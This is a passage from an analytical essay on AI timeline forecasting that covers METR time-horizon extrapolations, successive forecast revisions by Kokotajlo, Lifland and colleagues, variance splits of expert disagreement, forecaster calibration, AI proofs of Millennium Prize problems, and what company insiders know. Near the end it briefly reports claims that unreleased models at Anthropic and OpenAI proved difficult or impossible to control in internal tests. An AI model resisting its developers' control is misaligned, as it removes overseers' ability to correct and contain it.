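METR's chart of task lengths shows how such a gap can arise in practice. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

**Time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current)**

According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Newer models have longer horizons, but starting from one of them would give the same date if the trend is steady. A working year of 2,000 hours is 4,800 times as long as 25 minutes, so reaching it takes 12.2 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 4,800. If each doubling takes four months, that is 49 months, and an AI could do a year-long task in September 2029.

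| Required task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 8.6 | June 2028 | July 2029 | August 2030 |
| 1 working year | 12.2 | September 2029 | March 2031 | September 2032 |
| 3 working years | 13.8 | March 2030 | December 2031 | August 2033 |

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. All three are defensible readings of the same chart, but someone who trusts the whole record will expect AI to manage a year-long task two to three years later than someone who trusts the latest year.

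The target matters less, because tripling it adds only 1.6 doublings. The required reliability matters somewhat more. GPT-5's horizon at 50% reliability was 2 hours 17 minutes, and starting from that figure would make every date in the four-month column about ten months earlier.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who measured the doubling time while models were improving from 3 to 30 minutes would overestimate how fast later progress will be.

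### One group's changing forecasts

Kokotajlo and colleagues changed both parameters in their April 2026 update. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months and the required task length from three years to one year. In the table, this moves the date 27 months earlier, from December 2031 to September 2029. About 21 of those months come from the faster doubling.

Kokotajlo's published median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. These dates are earlier than the table's partly because the group's full model allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially and AI to speed up its own development. The score of a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, went into the trend, and its general impressiveness also persuaded Kokotajlo to shorten the required task. Both changes may be right, but they aren't independent evidence, because both are based on Claude Opus 4.6.

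Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid 2030, leaving the two co-authors two years apart. The small difference between their doubling times explains only about six months of that gap. In the comments under Kokotajlo and colleagues' update, a reader asked another forecaster about a similar gap. The forecaster's date for fully automated AI research had moved by two years, although extending the trend gave a date only about six months earlier than before. The forecaster replied that they now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI, and an earlier upward bend in the trend.

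By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists two "huge weaknesses": nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people strongly disagree about how far the trend will bend upwards. The group now gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at automated coding. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

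The uncertain parameter here, the uplift, is a fact about the present. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of an estimate from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic employees had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other two parameters unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They also adjusted the model's output differently. Halstead thought its 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Some members of the group had been allowing for deliberate slowdowns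 and others had not, so they agreed to assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

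They then forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human ones without AI. Their methods gave different dates:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the estimated acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
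| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| An exponential extension of the productivity gains that employees report | Mid 2028 |

The range is about a year and a half. If the full model must also match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May, its date moves later, because progress then looks less explosive. All the authors nevertheless concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

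Other readers of METR's report drew different conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thought many people were belatedly reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own pace. Anyone who had believed those statements would have learned little from METR's report. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel describes a larger change. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. He cites METR's findings and AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check.

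### What a change of parameters cannot explain

The dates in the first table cover about five years, far less than the gaps between many experts. Raising the target explains little of the difference. Even if automated coding required an AI to finish a task that would take one person a million working years, a four-month doubling time would produce that AI by spring 2036. A one-year target would give a date of 2050 only if the doubling time were about two years, much longer than any in METR's record. People who expect AI to take decades must therefore reject one of the formula's assumptions.

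Forecasters might doubt that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at a constant rate. Suppose A thinks each doubling will take 10% less time than the one before, and B thinks each will take 30% more. Both start from GPT-5's 25 minutes, assume the first doubling takes four months, and estimate when AI will complete tasks that take people a working year. A's date is January 2028 and B's is the end of 2051. On A's assumptions, AI could complete tasks of any length by December 2028, because even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total.

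This disagreement should not last long if both keep following the chart. By December 2026, A would have expected a horizon of about 12 hours and B a little over 3 hours, so new measurements ought to show which is closer. But METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

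Forecasters who agree about the trend can still doubt that it tracks real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on large programming tasks with cheap, easy checks and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress and a threefold difference equals about 6. If those ratios stay fixed, the choice of tasks moves the date by less than two years in total.

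But progress on harder-to-check work could follow a separate, slower trend. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

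These results fit two views. An optimist will say that models often failed at programming too, until companies trained them on it. A skeptic will answer that this training worked because a computer can check code automatically, whereas it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good. Several years of results on the same judgment tasks could settle the disagreement in a way that today's failures can't.

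Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked together at Epoch AI, but in its published discussion *Disagreements on AGI timelines* they disagreed about when AI would greatly accelerate economic growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected this to take at least 30 to 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15. Neither needed private information to reach his forecast, and they differed over how to interpret AI's impressive results in some areas and poor ones in others. Erdil thought that acting independently over long periods was a much harder problem than the specialized skills AI had already mastered.

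### The feedback loop

Erdil's debate with Kokotajlo, described at the start, was mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without more chips. In the interview with Patel, Erdil added that the speedup would also have to work with roughly fixed real-world data and last long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months.

Both sides can accept that AI already speeds up research. They disagree about whether each new improvement will take less time than the last. If better AI researchers find improvements faster, progress accelerates, as in A's version of the trend. If good ideas run out faster than the researchers improve, or experiments have to wait for chips, each improvement takes longer, as in B's. Progress so far is weak evidence about this because the supply of chips has also been growing. Mowshowitz makes the related point that, in any accelerating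 trend, small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates.

Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research to quickly remove many of AI's other weaknesses, including its need for so much data. Erdil also expects AI to improve a lot soon. For 2027 he predicts AIs that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo's probability of more than 50% and Erdil's 20% seem to reflect different models of the feedback loop more than different knowledge of current AI. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, though, so private results could still have influenced his model.

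### Separating the pace of progress from its effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* measured how much of the disagreement about AI's effects on the American economy is about AI's progress and how much is about what follows from that progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios described what AI could do, but not how widely people would use it.

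Respondents then forecast economic outcomes overall and for each scenario. For GDP growth in 2050, the median economist predicted 2.5% overall and 3.5% after rapid progress. The median AI expert predicted 3.0% and 5.3%. AI experts' answers varied most for the rapid scenario, where the middle half ran from 3.1% to 10%.

The researchers extended the law of total variance to separate scenarios as well as people. Let Y be the outcome, I a forecaster chosen at random, and R equal to 1 if progress is rapid and 0 if it is slow or moderate. Writing E for an average and Var for a variance:

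**Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])**

The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. B gives it a 10% chance, and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The table gives the four terms in order, first for A and B and then for all the economists and AI experts in the survey.

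| Source of variance | A and B | GDP growth, 2050 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome once the scenario is known | 7.8% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3.1% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

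A and B disagree mainly about the pace of AI, but by this measure pace accounts for little of the disagreement among real experts. About 99% of their disagreement about GDP growth in 2050 was about what the economy would do in a given scenario. The researchers present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's view that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mainly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

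Experts disagree about pace, even though it accounts for a tiny share of the variance in GDP forecasts. The middle half gave rapid progress a 5% to 20% chance. But this disagreement affects GDP forecasts only to the extent that experts expect rapid progress to change GDP. For A and B, the pooled forecast is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.2% without it, a difference of 5.4 points. In the survey, the median expert expected 4% growth in 2050 after rapid progress and 3% after moderate progress. Because that difference is only one point, even a large disagreement about the chance of rapid progress would add little to the variance.

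The scenarios also stop in 2030. Suppose two experts both expect moderate progress until then, but one expects human-level AI in 2035 and the other in 2060. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ because they disagree about the pace of AI, yet the method counts this as disagreement about its effects. The method also counts disagreement about slow versus moderate progress as disagreement about effects, because its formula combines those two scenarios. The results for 2030 avoid the problem of later progress, but about 97% of the experts' disagreement about GDP growth that year was still within scenarios.

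The survey asked about economic outcomes, not arrival dates, but the same method could work for full automation of labor. A panel could estimate the chance that METR's 80% horizon reaches one working year by the end of 2029, and then forecast full automation twice, once assuming that it does and once assuming that it doesn't. Here are two ways the answers might come out:

| | Chance of reaching the horizon | Full automation if it does | Full automation if it doesn't | Average date |
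|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, disagreeing about the trend | 80% | 2032 | 2048 | 2035 |
| B, disagreeing about the trend | 20% | 2032 | 2048 | 2045 |
| A, disagreeing about what follows | 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 |
| B, disagreeing about what follows | 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2045 |

The average dates look the same in both cases, but A and B would react differently to METR's results. If they disagree about the trend, they will agree on a date as soon as they know whether AI reached the horizon, but if they disagree about what follows, the result will shift both their dates and leave them ten years apart. In a real panel, some people would say that full automation may never happen, so they would have no average date. Researchers could instead ask for the chance of full automation by 2045, both if AI reaches the horizon and if it doesn't, and split the variance of that yes-or-no outcome.

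The split would show where private information might matter, but it wouldn't prove that anyone has it. A could base an 80% chance for the horizon on either an unreleased model or the public chart.

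## Whether experts are overconfident

Nobody can score a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) until HLMI arrives. But forecasts that differ can't all be right, so their spread sets a minimum for the group's errors. If people state ranges too narrow to allow for that minimum, at least some of them are probably overconfident, regardless of who turns out to be right.

### A minimum for the errors

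Take forecasters A and B again, with central dates of 2032 and 2044, and suppose HLMI arrives in 2035. A is three years off and B is nine, so their squared errors are 9 and 81, which average 45. The average of their dates, 2038, is three years off, so the squared crowd error is 9. Between-forecaster disagreement, D, is 36. These numbers fit together exactly:

**Average squared individual error = squared crowd error + D**

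This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any number of people and any outcome, as long as the crowd's forecast is the mean of the individual ones. Since the crowd's squared error can't be negative, the average squared individual error must be at least D. For A and B, that average will be at least 36 whatever year HLMI arrives, and exactly 36 only if it arrives in 2038. But their stated ranges imply a variance, W, of only about 10.

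One bad result doesn't make anyone miscalibrated. Over many questions, though, calibrated forecasters' squared errors should average out to the variance they state. In expectation, then:

**W = squared crowd error + D, if forecasters are calibrated**

So among calibrated forecasters, D can't exceed W in the long run, and the two can be equal only if the crowd's average is right every time. The signal model gave the same limit, but only for people who share a prior and weigh their evidence correctly, while the identity holds without either assumption. Whether people disagree because of private information, rival models or careless answers, their ranges should be wide enough for the errors they make.

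If everyone on the imaginary panel with vague clues thought the clues typically missed by about 12 points, when they actually miss by 20, they would give the clues 40% of the weight instead of the correct 20%. The panel would then break the limit.

| | Vague clues, weighted correctly | Sharp clues, weighted correctly | Vague clues, trusted too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, D | 16 | 16 | 64 |
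| Squared crowd error | 64 | 4 | 36 |
| Average squared individual error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Variance people state, W | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Between-forecaster share, D/(D + W) | 17% | 44% | 52% |

In the last column, people are overconfident: they state a variance of 60, but their errors have a variance of 100. A researcher could suspect this before seeing any results, because D is larger than W.

LEAP's experts have almost the same split as that overconfident panel, with 51% of the variance between forecasters (D) and 49% within them (W). W is therefore slightly too small even if the crowd's average forecast is always right, and it was wrong about FrontierMath. If the crowd's squared error is typically a quarter of D, the experts' ranges should be about 14% wider, and if it equals D, about 44% wider. For members of the public, Murphy and colleagues put the within-forecaster share at only 37%,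 so their ranges should be at least 30% wider, however accurate their average forecast is.

Murphy and colleagues don't draw this inference, and it depends on some shaky figures. The 51% is the average of the shares for each question, some of which are well within the limit and others beyond it. Averaging them is reasonable only if people are about equally well calibrated on questions that divide them and on questions that don't.

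W is also partly guesswork. Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Half of the probability in each forecast lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where the curve may not match what the panelist believes. If the panelists believed extreme results were more likely than the curves imply, the true W is larger. Raising W by half would make the split 59% within and 41% between, and would allow a squared crowd error of about 44% of D.

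The limit applies only over many questions, but a single surprise about AI can affect most of LEAP's questions at once. The split makes it likely that the experts are somewhat overconfident on average, but we can't tell from it which of them are.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some shorter-run forecasts can now be checked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from its persuasion tournament, including three on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI reached by mid-2025, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI also won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, which experts had given about a 9% chance and superforecasters about 2%.

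A calibrated forecaster should sometimes see results this surprising, since events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. The benchmark results alone are therefore only weak evidence that the superforecasters were overconfident, and hardly any evidence that the experts were, but the surprises all went in the same direction.

The AI professionals in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed had a more mixed record. Besides FrontierMath, where their median was almost exact, they forecast these results for the end of 2025:

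| Question | Figure respondents saw | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
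| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was too low four times and too high twice, and it was very accurate on RE-Bench. Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. Respondents correctly noted that companies were working hard to raise their SWE-Bench scores, but this led them to expect a larger increase than occurred.

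Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge by.

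These medians don't show whether people's ranges were too narrow. Checking that requires comparing the ranges with the results, and Todd is one of the few forecasters to have published such a comparison. He counts three of his forecasts as inside his ranges and two as much too low. If his ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, like those LEAP asks for, about half of the results should fall inside them, and three out of five is as close to half as five forecasts allow.

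The two misses were large, however. He predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, AI scored 94% by September 2026. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030.

Todd's tally is also provisional, because two of the three successes were forecasts for the end of 2026 that he scored in October. He had predicted that by the deadline AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time and the leading AI companies would have annualized revenue of $225 billion, a figure he now thinks may be too high. Scoring early makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did, because a forecast fails as soon as a record score passes its range, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until the deadline.

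Some forecasts missed because they relied on old figures that everyone had seen. According to Todd, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But the Forecasting Research Institute had told the panel that the starting figure was 2%, and a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1% for November 2024. So although the forecasters underestimated the level of use, they apparently overestimated its growth, expecting it to double when it grew by about 40%.

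The revenue question in the other survey had a similar flaw. Its $4.7 billion starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's growth rate to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which is closer to $30.4 billion but still far too low.

People who expect very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, so something they expected to take a year would take about eighteen months. By July 2026, newer data suggested about 75%.

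*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. The scenario also showed what its writers thought was most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so they would have expected reality to run somewhat behind it.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert said 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

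Panelists with high forecasts often cited a public remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate publicity. So at least part of the disagreement was about how much to believe a public statement.

By August 2025, 18 people had answered a similar question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Traders in a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, were much more optimistic.

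| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Play-money traders | July 2025 | 55% chance in 2025–2029 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 20% by the end of 2030, 60% by the end of 2040 |
| Metaculus forecasters | August 2025 | 26.8% before 2030, median of August 2035 |
| Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median of December 2035 |

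On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), in which an internal AI system proves that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day using several proof-checking programs.

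Three months before the first proof, the median Metaculus forecast still put it nine years away, at a slightly later date than the previous summer's median. OpenAI's staff were surprised too, so access to the model evidently wasn't enough to foresee the result. The company had its model try all six unsolved problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

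Both proofs may take years to count officially. Under LEAP's question, a proof counts only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI made an original and important contribution that people probably could not have made without it. The day after OpenAI's announcement, TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted that the institute had not accepted the proof.

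The Metaculus question is also stricter in requiring that the AI work independently and that a journal publish the proof after peer review. Alpöge guided Claude's search, so the Riemann proof seems to satisfy LEAP's condition about AI's role but not Metaculus's. Forecasters who allowed for slow committees and journals should have given later dates than if they were forecasting only the mathematics.

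Still, most of these forecasts were much too late about the mathematics. If a researcher with a median of 2054 thought a solution was equally likely each year until it came, they would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. The same calculation for LEAP's median forecast of 20% by 2030 gives between 4% and 5%. Todd, who is on the panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

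Events given a 4% chance rarely happen, but calibrated people who make many forecasts will see some of them happen. One event can't establish how often someone's 4% or 20% forecasts come true. Ten separate questions, each with a 20% forecast, would be much more informative, because if the forecasts were calibrated, five or more of the events would happen only about 3% of the time. The Riemann proof doesn't count as a separate test, since it came from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics.

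A single event also can't show which panelists had the best judgment. If it happens by 2040, everyone who said 81% or more will score better than everyone who said 30% or less. But a panelist who answers 100% to every question about AI would score best, despite being badly overconfident.

### Narrow ranges and slow forecasts

Forecasters whose ranges miss the outcome too often may be stating ranges that are too narrow, or their central forecasts may be consistently too high or too low. Suppose two panels forecast many benchmark scores, and everyone states an 80% range that extends 13 points above and below the central forecast. In the first panel, the central forecasts are right on average, but the errors are larger than the forecasters think. In the second, the forecasters judge the size of their random errors correctly, but every forecast is shifted 10 points too low.

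| | Ranges too narrow | Forecasts too low |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random error | 15 points | 10 points |
| Results inside the 80% range | 60% | 60% |
| Results above the range | 20% | 39% |
| Results below the range | 20% | 1% |
| Remedy | Widen the ranges by about half | Raise every forecast by 10 points |

We could distinguish the panels by checking the direction of their misses, but not by counting them. Comparing D with W can't reveal the second kind of error, because a mistake that everyone shares leaves D unchanged.

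Recent AI forecasts look more like the second panel. Results exceeded most people's forecasts for the tournament's benchmarks, cybersecurity, programming, company revenue and mathematics. The main exceptions are *AI 2027* and SWE-Bench. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

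This pattern is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the number of misses suggests, because dozens of misses in one direction might reflect a single reasonable guess that turned out wrong. Suppose that in early 2025 most forecasters, like Todd, were unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and forecast a rate halfway between it and the slower one. Nearly all their forecasts would then be too low if the fast trend continued and too high if it didn't.

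But forecasters who were that unsure should have stated ranges that included both trends. Todd's ranges for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro didn't reach the actual scores, so his forecasts on those two questions were both too low and too confident. The tournament's participants had also underestimated progress three years earlier, before anyone was arguing about the 2024 trend, so bad luck is less likely to be the whole explanation.

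Moving every AI forecast earlier to correct for this would still be risky. Many of the benchmark results came from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they are weaker evidence of how fast AI will learn other jobs. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### How forecasters respond to news

Economists also study overconfidence by comparing how far people move their forecasts with how wrong the new forecasts turn out to be. They fit a line to many observations:

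**Outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)**

If people use news correctly, b is zero, because nobody should be able to predict their errors from their latest forecast changes. If b is 0.5, the outcome tends to be 2 points above the new forecast after people raise it by 4 points, so they underreacted. If b is negative, they tended to overreact.

*Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors* (Taipliadis, 2025) describes two findings that seem to conflict. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found underreaction in the average forecast of economists, but Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found overreaction when they ran the same test on individual economists.

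A crowd's average forecast can move too little even when each person in it responds correctly to their own information. In the imaginary panel with vague clues, suppose the public estimate of a test score is 30% and the true score will be 40%. The private clues average 40%, but each person correctly gives their clue a fifth of the weight, so the average forecast rises by 2 points and is still 8 points too low. For the crowd, b is the 8-point error divided by the 2-point rise, or 4. For individuals, b is zero over many questions, because each person made the best use of what they knew.

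Now let everyone trust their clues too much:

| Weight people give their private clue | b for the average forecast | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the correct weight | 4 | 0 |
| 40%, too much | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Private mistakes cause the individual overreaction, and they cancel in the average, leaving the crowd's failure to use all the clues together. Without private information, b would be zero for both the crowd and individuals if everyone used the same public news correctly, and positive for both if everyone underreacted to it by the same amount. Running the test on both can therefore help detect private information as well as overconfidence. The crowd result isn't conclusive by itself, though, because b will also be positive if some people haven't updated yet.

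People may also respond differently to public and private news. Broer and Kohlhas (2022) found that some forecasters overreact to public information while others underreact to it. Taipliadis studied stock analysts' daily forecasts of company revenue and estimated how much of each change came from public news, private news and corrections of earlier mistakes. When news justified raising a forecast by 1%, the average analyst raised it by about 0.97% if the news was public and 1.08% if it was private.

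Those mistakes are small, and the evidence for them is mixed. When Eva and Winkler (2023) estimated b from past economic forecasts, their estimates did very little to help predict later errors. Taipliadis found the same with total revisions, but he could predict later errors much better when he separated public from private news. He suggests that the two kinds of mistake had offset each other.

For AI, hardly anyone has collected the necessary data. The survey by Binksmith and colleagues comes close. Its median FrontierMath forecast went from much too low before o3 was announced to somewhat too high afterward, which looks like overreaction to public news. But different people answered before and after, so we can't see how any individual revised their forecast, and the evidence comes from only one question.

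A proper test requires the same people to forecast the same outcome at least twice before it is known. LEAP could provide such forecasts, since the Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat some questions every year. In 2025 it asked what percentage of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide in 2027. If the panelists answer this question again in 2026, researchers can compare the change in each panelist's forecast with the error in the second forecast early in 2028.

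Careless answers would still look like overreaction. If someone mistakenly answers 10 points too high in the second round, the revision is also 10 points too high, and the outcome is likely to fall below the new forecast. A third round would help to expose the mistake. The researchers would also need results from several years, since an unexpected slowdown in 2027 could make most of the new forecasts too high at once.

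There is no outcome for HLMI yet, but researchers can still check whether one revision to a forecast predicts the next. Forecasters who use news correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long series of revisions in the same direction suggests underreaction. Kokotajlo and colleagues intend to update their forecasts every quarter, which makes them good candidates for this test. In April 2026 they moved their dates for automated coding earlier, and in November Lifland and colleagues also moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher earlier. Two consecutive revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance, so the test will need many more updates and forecasters.

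## What people inside AI companies know

OpenAI's staff didn't expect their internal system to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but they knew before anyone else that it had. People who work at AI companies can know at least three things that outsiders don't: how well unreleased models perform, what their company plans to train next, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

### What insiders can see

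In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of what the models can do is already public. For example, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis used an unreleased research version of Claude.

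When a company announces such a result, outsiders learn that the model succeeded, but usually not what the attempt cost, how many other problems the model failed at, or whether it could also run an office. Companies choose which results to announce, so the announcements probably make a hidden model look better than its full record would. Some employees can see that record. According to Mills, no internal model yet far surpasses people in virtually every field.

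Knowing a company's plans can push a forecast later as well as earlier. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

The same secret can move two forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose an employee learns that a new model can do almost any office job, and that the company will never sell it. The employee should then expect HLMI sooner, because HLMI depends only on what machines can do. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system on sale, so the employee may expect AGI later.

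Employees can also see how much AI helps with their own work. Outsiders have had to guess, and the estimates available to Kokotajlo's group in August varied enough to move its date for automated coding by about two and a half years.

Insiders lack a lot of information. Anthropic employees can't see OpenAI's results, and Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies.

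### How much a hidden lead can explain

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best public score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a hidden model is x points ahead of the best public one, then at that pace:

**Value of the lead in years = x ÷ 14**

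A lead of 7 points corresponds to six months, and a lead of 28 points to two years. The first record-setting reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. If a hidden model led Claude Fable 5 by the same margin, about 25 points, its lead would correspond to a little under two years.

For private information to explain the twelve-year gap between forecasters A and B in the original example, A would have to know of a model 168 points ahead. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 is only 108 points ahead of a small chatbot released in April 2023.

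Even a real lead isn't entirely private information. Outsiders know that companies have better models than they sell, so they can allow for this. If outsiders assume a lead of six months and employees know that it is a year, private information explains only six months of their disagreement. Small leads are also hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about 6 points wide, or roughly five months of progress.

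### When a hidden result changes the trend

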